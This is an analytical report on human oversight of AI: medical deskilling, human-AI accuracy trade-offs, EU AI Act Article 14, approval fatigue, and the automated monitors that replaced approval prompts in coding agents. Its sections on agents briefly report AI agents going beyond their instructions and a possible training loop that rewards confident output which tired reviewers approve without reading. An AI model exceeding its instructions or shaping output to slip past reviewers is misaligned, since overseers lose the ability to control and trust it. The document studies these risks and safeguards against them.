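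*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. Such deskilling is therefore plausible, and Bainbridge's reasoning gives grounds to expect it, but nobody has yet demonstrated it in a trial designed to isolate the cause.

### What the software adds while it is on

The evidence that AI helps detection is stronger. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which software raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If we assume, pessimistically, that the detection rate in every control group had already fallen as much as the Polish doctors' did, only about two of those eight points would be a real improvement over doctors who had never used AI.

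The gain is smaller for doctors who are already good. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 report of a randomised trial at centres with high detection rates, the software was no worse than standard practice but not clearly better, although junior doctors benefited. The trial also showed no improvement in detecting advanced adenomas. Elsewhere, much of the extra yield consists of very small adenomas, according to the 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. Doctors who use the software also remove 11% to 39% more polyps that turn out to be harmless, and each removal carries some risk and expense. No randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths, so the harm of switching it off is hard to estimate.

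### How a doctor can lower the AI's accuracy

Colonoscopy software highlights areas for the doctor to examine, but in much of medicine AI can now offer a complete diagnosis, which the doctor decides whether to accept. Laws or professional rules may require the doctor's approval, but that doesn't mean it improves the diagnosis.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. The combinations did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both partners when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI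 alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better partner on tasks where people chose among fixed options, such as a yes-or-no diagnosis. On tasks that involved creating something, they showed a gain small enough to be due to chance.

In one set of experiments in the analysis, for example, the AI was right about which hotel reviews were fake 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves over the AI.

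To see how this works, suppose that 1,000 patients need a yes-or-no diagnosis. The AI is right about 900 of them and the doctor about 700, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right about 630 patients and both wrong about 30. The AI alone is right about 270, and the doctor alone about 70. The doctor has the final say and uses it fairly well. She overrules the AI for 60 of the 70 patients where she is right and it is wrong, and for only 80 of the 270 where she is wrong and it is right. Together they diagnose

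630 + 60 + 190 = 880

patients correctly. This is far better than the doctor's 700, but 20 fewer than the AI would have got right without her. To break even, she would have to be almost four times as likely to overrule the AI when she is right as when she is wrong, because she has almost four times as many opportunities to do harm. If the AI improved to 980 correct answers, she would have to be 21 times as likely. In practice, doctors and AI probably struggle with some of the same cases, which leaves the doctor even fewer errors to correct.

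The result has so far held for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) limited their update, in *AutoAnalysis*, to such systems. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract their results, and checked samples of the agents' work themselves. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. The update also does not show how working with AI affects people's skills over the years.

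### Doctors against AI alone

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

In the newer trials, doctors gain more from AI but still do worse than AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. The doctors named the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5, a model from 2025, did so in 77.1% of cases on its own. Bad suggestions rarely misled the doctors, with only one of 69 correct answers becoming wrong after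 one. They lost far more by ignoring good advice. When the doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the doctor corrected it in only 85 of 178 cases. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite another 2026 trial in which doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on how they worked with it, while AI alone scored 90%.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found more reason to keep the doctor. They used real questions that physicians had sent to specialists, and scored each treatment plan by the good or harm it could do. Access to AI helped 101 American generalists, but they still scored below many AI systems alone, largely because they left out useful recommendations that the AI had given them. Had they included those recommendations, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and the AI they used. A doctor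 can add a missing test to a treatment plan without deleting anything the AI got right, whereas in my example of yes-or-no diagnosis, one answer has to replace the other. The AI systems also left gaps for doctors to fill. Depending on the system, their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly because they left something out.

AI does not yet outperform every doctor. Microsoft reported that its system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). But in another study, a modern model did better than less experienced clinicians and worse than expert dermatologists (LaGrego, 2026, *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*). Most comparisons also use written cases, in which somebody has already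 collected and organised the facts. Bentegeac and colleagues point to a review in which language models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

### Ways to keep doctors in practice

The most direct remedy for deskilling is to schedule work without AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, propose periods of routine work or simulation with the software off, and separate checks of how doctors perform with and without it. They do not regard every lost habit as harmful, since a doctor who no longer has to search each frame for polyps can concentrate more on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. Two other correspondents, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, want regular sessions without AI for trainees,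 who might otherwise never learn to search systematically.

The Polish study weakens the case for this proposal. After the software arrived, doctors did 648 of the 1,382 examinations with it off, far more unassisted practice than a hospital would be likely to schedule. If AI caused the fall in detection, all that practice did not prevent it, and if something else did, the study gives no evidence of a loss that practice would need to prevent. Unassisted sessions might still slow a decline over many years or help trainees acquire the skill, but three months of data from experienced doctors cannot show whether they do.

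Another approach is for doctors to make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, an order that some software enforces. They then practise on every patient, and every patient still gets the AI's help. The doctors in the kidney trial worked this way and took no longer than the group without AI. However, their first answers were right in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the other group. The difference may be due to chance, or the doctors may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment with mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Judging first also does not fully protect doctors from the AI's errors. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who had already reached a correct diagnosis occasionally dropped it for the AI's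 wrong one.

Hospitals could also divide the work, giving some cases or parts of cases to AI and the rest to doctors, so that nobody overrules a better judge. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had tried a fixed division like this, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the labour, though they caution that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. A division works only if the hospital can tell in advance which cases the doctor will judge better. It also preserves skill only in the work that doctors keep. If AI takes the simple cases, doctors see only difficult ones, without the routine experience that makes them manageable. Doctors' share of the work also shrinks as the AI improves.

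### What unassisted practice costs patients

Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and turns the software off for 100 of them. If the software raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, about eight of those 100 patients will have no adenoma found, when at least one would have been found with the software on. Most of these adenomas would be tiny and unlikely to become cancer, so the harm is much smaller than it may first appear. Still, these patients bear that harm so that their doctor can do better for other patients.

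Suppose also that breakdowns leave the clinic without software for ten examinations a year, and that the practice prevents a loss of skill as large as the whole Polish fall, six percentage points. It then prevents 0.6 of a missed case a year, at a cost of eight. In general, let p be the share of examinations the clinic uses for practice, q the share hit by breakdowns, B the software's benefit and L the loss that practice prevents. Counting breakdowns alone, practice is worthwhile only if

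pB < qL

With B at 8.1 and L at 6.0, p must be less than about three quarters of q. A clinic that loses its software for ten examinations a year could justify about seven practice examinations rather than 100.

If unassisted practice also improves doctors' detection when the software is on, the 100 practice examinations would benefit the other 900 patients. An improvement of only 0.9 percentage points would make up for the detections missed during practice. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested whether unassisted practice has this effect. A trial that did would be more useful to hospitals than another study that only measures unassisted detection.

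How much patients lose when the software is off also depends on the doctor's experience. In Norway, the software made no measurable difference to experienced doctors, so their patients would lose little without it. With the software, the share of examinations in which less experienced doctors found polyps was 7.6 percentage points higher, but these doctors also most need to learn to work without it. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the software to trainees first, which is sensible for today's patients but could leave those trainees dependent on it.

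In Poland, the researchers did not need individual consent to turn the software on or off, partly because colonoscopy with and without AI were both routine care. That argument is fair as long as doctors disagree about whether the software helps. In their reply to letters about their study, printed alongside van de Sande and colleagues' proposal, the Polish researchers note that randomised trials show a benefit and many observational studies do not. If a future trial showed that the software prevents cancer, a clinic would have to tell patients and get their consent before switching it off. Teaching hospitals already ask patients to accept treatment from trainees, but there a supervisor can step in when a trainee misses something.

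A clinic could reduce the burden by using simulators, or by keeping the software on for high-risk patients. It could also run the software silently and reveal its findings only after the doctor had inspected each section of bowel. The doctor would still have to search unaided, but the software could then point out missed adenomas, and the procedure would take only a few minutes longer. That seems much easier to defend than withholding the software, as long as doctors search just as carefully when they know it will check for what they missed.

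### When the skill is worth keeping

Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, argues that health professionals should keep their original diagnostic skills because cyber-attacks and IT failures can suddenly make AI unavailable. This matters most for urgent work, such as reading the scan of a patient who has just had a stroke. Clinics can postpone most colonoscopies for a week, so the case for practising without AI is stronger in emergency medicine than in endoscopy, which supplied most of the evidence.

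AI can also keep running while giving wrong results. Software that works well on the patients in its training data may do badly on others, and the screen may show no sign of it. Pedersen and colleagues warn that dangerous tissue in patients with inflammatory bowel disease may look different from what their software was trained to detect. Wu and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse when they changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

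Such failures can justify keeping a doctor who normally makes the results slightly worse. Suppose the AI in the earlier example is right about only 600 of every 1,000 patients in some new group, while the doctor is still right about 700 and overrules it at the same rates as before. Together they now get about 787 right, 187 more than the AI alone. Among ordinary patients, they get 20 fewer right per 1,000 than the AI alone. Keeping her therefore increases the total number of correct diagnoses if patients of the new kind make up at least about a tenth of the total and she has kept her skill. If they are rarer, the hospital would do better to identify them and send only them to her.

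The doctor's knowledge can matter even when the AI makes the diagnosis. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a model's diagnoses improved when it received an expert's reasoning and got worse when the reasoning was misleading. A doctor who can no longer recognise an important symptom may not tell the AI about it.

Somebody also has to check whether the AI is still accurate. Bainbridge's objection applies here, since a doctor who is less accurate than the AI cannot reliably judge its individual answers. Hospitals can avoid part of the problem by comparing those answers with laboratory results and with what later happens to patients. Where the right answer depends on judgement, they need a few outstanding specialists, like the dermatologists who beat the AI, rather than a whole profession with average skill at diagnosing without AI. But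 specialists become outstanding by diagnosing many patients themselves.

A hospital has little incentive to pay for that training. Sessions without AI may lower its detection rate this year, while a doctor who keeps her skills may use them years later at another hospital. Van de Sande and colleagues propose separate checks of performance without AI, which would at least reveal a decline. But a hospital could still cancel the sessions when its waiting list grew, unless a regulator required every hospital to hold them.

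## Approval steps and deliberate friction in AI agents

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, grade exams or identify people by their faces. An agent that writes code or pays invoices usually falls outside that class, so its developer decides when a person has to approve an action. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that users were approving requests without much thought, and both gave their coding agents a way to skip most of those requests.

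### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, overrule it, and bring the system to a safe stop. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the article does not require a person to approve every decision.

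The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. The Act's explanation, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified. The two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. The requirement does not bind police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although these authorities are the most able to detain somebody because of a match.

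How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each checker misses 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 4%. But suppose a fifth of the false matches are close lookalikes, which each checker misses 80% of the time, while each misses only 5% of the rest. The average is still 20%, but now both miss 13%. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for the same problem in software:

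P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

In this formula, b is the chance that a program's builder introduces a flaw in a given situation, t is the chance that the tester misses it, and E is the average over all situations. The covariance measures how much the builder and tester tend to fail in the same situations. In the face-matching example, it accounts for nine of the 13 percentage points. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. Article 14 requires separate verification but does not require checkers to compare the faces before they learn how confident the system is.

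None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment system that a private company buys in November 2027 and leaves unchanged might therefore never have to meet Article 14.

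### The objection that oversight rules give false comfort

Such laws assume that people are able to oversee the machine. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that the evidence contradicts this assumption. If he is right, the policies fail to catch errors and also let an agency point to the official who signs off each decision instead of defending a faulty algorithm. The official then takes the blame for errors that nobody in that position could have caught, and the agency and its supplier avoid questions about whether the algorithm should be used at all.

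Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could review the agency's case. Aviation regulators already treat proposals to remove the second pilot this way. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) raises a similar concern about recent American rules, which are making human review the default safeguard for AI in government.

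Article 14 is partly open to this objection. It requires oversight to be effective, and a strict regulator could read that as a demand for evidence. But it sets no test, and it covers only some of what makes an overseer effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework with four conditions. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own state (they must not be exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job well. Article 14 covers power and knowledge in detail but barely addresses tiredness or boredom.

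Faas and colleagues saw the effects of boredom in workshops with four groups of psychologists and computer scientists. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they could work out where the AI tended to go wrong, or concentrate on borderline cases where their judgement might change a student's mark. The workshops were small and did not measure whether the preferred approaches caught more errors.

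### When people stop reading the requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and described the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August of that year the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

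A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove inattention. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve about 99 of them. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check, in which a separate AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

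The testers caught only six commands that the automated check let through. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the human reviewer would have raised that share by about half a percentage point and interrupted every user all day.

Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when it runs for longer. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful, although a quarter of real interactive sessions start with all approval requests switched off. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic was also more cautious about the check in its earlier post. The check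 missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic conceded that someone who reviews every action carefully would arguably be worse off relying on it.

In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The agent now prompts a person only when it cannot find an acceptable way to proceed, for example after the check has blocked three actions in a row. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

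OpenAI made a similar change to its own coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that sessions with an automated reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often. In their illustration, the old system would have interrupted the user for 720 of 10,000 actions, and the new one for three. They also argue that frequent approval requests make people less safe, because frustrated users give the agent full access or write rules that allow too much. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the aim is to make everyday, low-risk actions frictionless and to stop riskier ones for review.

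These companies removed most of their approval steps because the steps annoyed users and caught little, as one would expect of a soft dependence. No competitor or regulator forced them to. But users do pay attention to some requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Users have opinions about plans, and they see one once per task instead of approving steps dozens of times a day. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) argues that people should need to monitor an AI system only on particular occasions and intervene only as an exception. It argues that a system needing routine correction is better replaced or reconfigured, since constant suspicion adds work and makes the person and machine together perform worse.

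### Whether overseeing wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further than describing approval fatigue and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." Someone supervising an agent has to pursue her own goal, judge each proposed action as an expert would, and keep track of a plan that may change while she reads it. Since the agent produces more than she can read, she falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing or assuming that the plan describes what the agent will do. She also loses skill from lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned plant operators would.

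Anthropic's test supports the claim that attention declines within a session, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the hastiest from the start. The lasting loss of skill is less certain, because Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on studies of people who use AI rather than oversee it, and the medical evidence for deskilling is still unsettled.

They also describe a feedback loop that could make the agent worse. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. A tired reviewer approves anything that looks confident and is easy to skim. If developers count each approval as a success, training favours that kind of output, which gives the next reviewer less reason to look closely. This can happen without the developer intending it. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments, 20 of them wrong, to a clerk who is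 as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. She approves about 17 of the 20, and the developer counts all 17 as successes.

Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not report a measured case. A developer could weaken the loop by comparing approvals with something the reviewer does not control, such as the payments suppliers later dispute.

### Four safeguards for the payment clerk

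To counter these problems, Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty mechanisms. Some slow reviewers down when they decide, some determine which decisions the reviewer sees, and some monitor the quality of the reviews. Others concern training, working hours and job design. Suppose the payment clerk from earlier works with an agent that prepares 200 payments a day. Four mechanisms would work as follows.

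Action gating stops an agent before a consequential step. Suppose a company lets its agent pay known suppliers up to $5,000 when the invoice matches the order and the delivery note. If a payment is larger or goes to a new bank account, the software holds it. It shows a clerk what is unusual, such as the old and new account numbers, and lets her pay the old account, pay the new one, or hold the money while she telephones the supplier. The agent cannot continue until she has chosen. If this happens eight times a day and takes five minutes each time, she spends 40 minutes on it. Checking all 200 of the day's payments for a minute each would take her more than three hours.

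With pre-commitment, the clerk judges first, as the doctors in the kidney trial did. For each of the eight payments, the software shows her the invoice, the order and the delivery note, but hides the agent's recommendation until she has entered the amount she would pay and a short reason. She may then change her answer, but the software keeps both versions so that she and her manager can later see how often she switched and whether she was right to.

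Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, test whether the clerk is still paying attention. Each week her manager adds a few faulty payments to the queue, such as a duplicate invoice or an amount with an extra zero. The software blocks these payments, even if she approves them. Whether she catches or approves one, the software immediately tells her it was a test. If she approved it, her manager may suggest a break or move her to other work for the afternoon.

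Unaided practice keeps up her knowledge of the work. Every Friday a colleague takes over her approvals while she processes 20 invoices without the agent, finding each order, checking the delivery and deciding what to pay. The swap also provides rotation, another mechanism on the list, because it breaks up long periods of approving.

The list also includes a lighter version of pre-commitment, in which the clerk decides whether and when to see the agent's suggestion. Role separation would prevent anyone who gains from the payment, such as the manager who ordered the goods, from approving it.

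Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, role separation and planted errors still work when the reviewer's judgement is failing, because they don't depend on it. Pre-commitment does, since a tired clerk can type the invoice total without looking at anything else. Mitchell and colleagues admit that measuring reviewers is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, and that a measure can become a target. For example, a clerk whose manager tracks her time on each review can leave the window open. The researchers recommend combining several mechanisms but have not tested any combination.

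### Making people think first

Researchers have tested some of these mechanisms individually. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people think before they accept an answer. Doctors already used similar steps, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In the study, 199 online workers were shown pictures of meals and asked to choose the ingredient in each with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour.

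One group worked without AI. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation. When the AI was unsure, one of these groups also saw its confidence level. Of the other three groups, one had to click a button to see the suggestion, one had to wait 30 seconds for it, and one had to make an initial choice before seeing the suggestion and deciding whether to change.

People over-rely on an AI when they accept a wrong suggestion but would have chosen better alone. The three designs that made people do something before seeing the suggestion reduced over-reliance compared with the two that showed it at once, though some people in every group still followed bad advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, finding them harder to use and trusting them less. A developer who chose between these designs by asking users would therefore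 tend to pick the less effective ones. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than people who do not.

The meal task was very different from supervising an agent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not make the task feel more demanding. Doing both worked less well, so more friction does not necessarily make people more careful. Participants again misjudged what helped them, because they thought the questions about changing a step were more useful.

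Help that seems likely to encourage thinking can also discourage it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and false statements. They showed some participants three possible answers from an AI, each with a reason, hoping that the alternatives would help people recognise a wrong answer. On questions that the AI got wrong, a majority of three people chose the right answer 36.7% of the time without this help, but only 20.6% of the time with it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people also agreed with the AI more often when it was right. The groups may have differed in other ways, so the help may not explain the whole difference. But the result is a warning about action gating, which may also give people a list of options chosen by a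 machine.

Shi and colleagues also found a reason to keep people involved. When people worked without help, they were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. The mistakes of people and AI also overlapped less than those of two different AI models, which suggests that a person can add something that a second model cannot. In Anthropic's test, people would have added only half a percentage point. Some of the difference arises because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are difficult for AI. Their participants also had to answer a question, whereas Anthropic's testers only had to press a button. However, nobody has yet found a reliable way to know whom to believe. The methods Shi and colleagues tried did no better on average than using whichever was more accurate,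 the people or the AI.

### What it costs to pay for attention

A company might pay people to check an AI's work carefully, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as the AI's errors become rarer. To see why, suppose that checking a payment properly takes a clerk a minute, which is worth 50 cents to her. The company cannot see whether she has checked. It finds out only later whether the payment was right, and pays her a bonus if it was.

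If she checks, she always gets the bonus w, but spends effort worth c. If she approves without looking, she still gets the bonus unless the payment happens to be wrong, which has probability p. Checking is worth her while only if

w − c ≥ (1 − p)w, which means w ≥ c/p

The company, in turn, gains from her checking only if the loss it avoids, averaged over all payments, is larger than the bonus.

| Wrong payments | Bonus needed per payment | Loss per error needed to justify it |
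|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $50 million |

Each time errors become ten times rarer, the bonus has to be ten times larger, and the loss that would justify it has to be a hundred times larger. No company would pay a clerk $500 to approve an invoice. It pays her an ordinary wage and relies on her conscience or her fear of losing her job to make her check the invoice.

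The company could instead reward her for each error she catches. If one payment in 10,000 has an error, it would have to pay her $5,000 for each catch, which averages only 50 cents per payment. But at 200 payments a day, she would catch an error about once every 50 working days. She could go months without a reward and might reasonably stop looking.

Planted errors solve this part of the problem. If her manager plants one error for every 100 payments and the company pays her $50 for each error she catches, real or planted, she earns about $100 a day by checking carefully, however rare real errors become. She might learn to recognise the planted errors and still miss real ones that look different, so her manager would have to keep changing the planted ones.

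Even then, the company pays 50 cents for each payment she checks. It spends $50 to catch each real error when one payment in 100 is wrong, and $5,000 when one in 10,000 is. Planted errors can keep her attentive, but they don't reduce this cost. As agents improve, checking every payment will make sense only where a single error is very costly. In other cases, the company will do better to send her only the payments most likely to be wrong.

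### Effort that the user would rather skip

People dislike the most effective forms of friction, so many would turn them off if they could. Whether a designer should let them depends on who would be harmed. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel a competent adult to prevent harm to others, but not for that adult's own good. He accepted holding back someone about to step onto a bridge they don't know is unsafe, since they don't want to fall into the river. But he thought someone who knows the risk and still wants to cross should be free to do so.

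A programmer who uses an agent on a hobby project and has a backup of everything loses only an evening if the agent deletes her files. A designer who makes her wait 30 seconds before each suggestion, with no way to turn the delay off, is treating her as unable to manage her own affairs. The usual reply is that her choice is not well informed. She may believe she reads each request carefully, when the evidence suggests most people do not, and a gradual loss of skill would be hard for her to notice. This is a good reason to warn her, and perhaps to leave the friction on by default, but once she understands the risk, she should be free to turn it off.

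A user might also want the friction. If she knows that she gets careless late at night, she could set the agent to demand a written reason after ten o'clock and to refuse to change the setting before morning. The agent would then override what she wants at midnight, but only because she chose this when she was thinking clearly. Forcing the same rule on everyone would probably achieve little, because annoyed users can switch to a less demanding tool. If the results from Buçinca and colleagues apply here, the rule would also be least helpful to people who do not enjoy careful thinking.

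When somebody else bears the risk, their interests can justify imposing extra effort on a competent user who would prefer to skip it. A supplier whose payment goes to a criminal's account has not agreed to the clerk's shortcuts, and neither have customers whose records an agent deletes. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai chooses to make this distinction in his own work. He lets the agent write all his code without asking for approval, but goes back to checking each step when it reviews another person's proposed changes on his behalf.

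However, the risk of harm to others justifies demanding effort from users only if that effort protects those people. If an automated check catches 89% of dangerous commands and a person clicking through requests catches 14%, the people at risk are better off with the automated check. A user who then declines to click puts them in no more danger. A designer who insists on the clicks needs a different justification, such as making somebody answerable for the result, and should say so instead of calling the clicks a safety measure.

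Ghanem's criteria for how much freedom to give an AI system help identify where human effort is worth imposing. They are how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can undo them, how urgent the decision is, how easily someone can verify it, and whether an attacker might be involved. All five favor requiring human approval for a payment to a new bank account. The money may be impossible to recover, fraudsters often trick people into making such payments, an hour's delay rarely matters, and one phone call can confirm whether the request is real. Almost none of the criteria favor requiring approval for spelling corrections in an internal report.

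Loss of skill is harder to classify. A person who lets her writing get worse mostly harms herself, but a clerk or a pilot who loses her skills may be unable to help the people who rely on her. An employer can reasonably make practice part of such a job, as airlines do with simulator training. Employees can still object that the effort is pointless, which is a different complaint from paternalism and often a stronger one. If a rule requires two people to confirm a face match, they can hardly say it treats them like children, since it protects a stranger from a wrongful accusation. But if they only click to confirm what the system has told them, the rule doesn't make the stranger any safer, and they can fairly complain that it wastes their time.

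## The dockworkers' contract: human work kept by bargaining

A union contract bans fully automated container terminals on the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts until the end of September 2030. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union, negotiated it with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines and terminal operators. Employers accepted the ban because a strike would have cost them more. No regulator asked for it, and the union did not have to show that people make a terminal safer.

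### The strike and the settlement

The dispute began before the previous contract ran out. That contract barred semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and job protection (Fortune, 2024). In June 2024 the ILA broke off talks, saying that two employers were using automatic gates to let trucks into the port of Mobile, Alabama, without union labour (Steel Market Update, 2024).

On 1 October 2024, dockworkers from Maine to Texas walked out in their first coastwide strike since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. They went back after three days with a promise of 62% more pay over six years, but with automation unresolved. Maritime Professional's *US Port Labor Talks to Resume on Tuesday* reports that the union hoped to reverse its earlier concessions on semi-automated cranes that stack containers, while the employers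 considered those cranes essential to staying competitive. A second strike, at ports that handle more than half of American ocean imports, could have started on 15 January 2025.

The two sides settled a week before that date, and nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract in February. President Biden and President-elect Trump had both helped the union. Biden declined to use the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law that lets a president seek a court order to suspend a strike, and Trump publicly backed the dockworkers against automation.

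### What the contract allows and forbids

USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* bans any terminal or cargo-handling equipment that is "devoid of human interaction". A crane that only needs somebody to press a start button would satisfy that phrase, but the contract has stricter rules for particular machines. Terminals may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. They may add semi-automated cranes in the yard, where containers are stored, but an ILA operator must control the movement of the cargo whenever one of these cranes serves a ship or a truck.

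The yard cranes caused much of the argument because operators run them from an office and one person can handle several at a time, according to the Journal of Commerce (2024). The contract now requires at least one operator for each new crane while a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. When it is serving only ships, local negotiators decide the number. Cranes already in use keep their existing staffing. Before the text became public, Labor Notes had reported a broader requirement of a job for every semi-automated crane, old or new.

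A terminal that wants new technology must notify the union before buying it and describe how it would affect safety, productivity and staffing. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree. If they don't, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the remaining issues. Any dispute left after that goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The process can take about seven months, plus the hearing. The union can delay a semi-automated crane and bargain over its crew, but it has no permanent veto. Brian Lynch, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought the deal opened the door "a little more" to automation.

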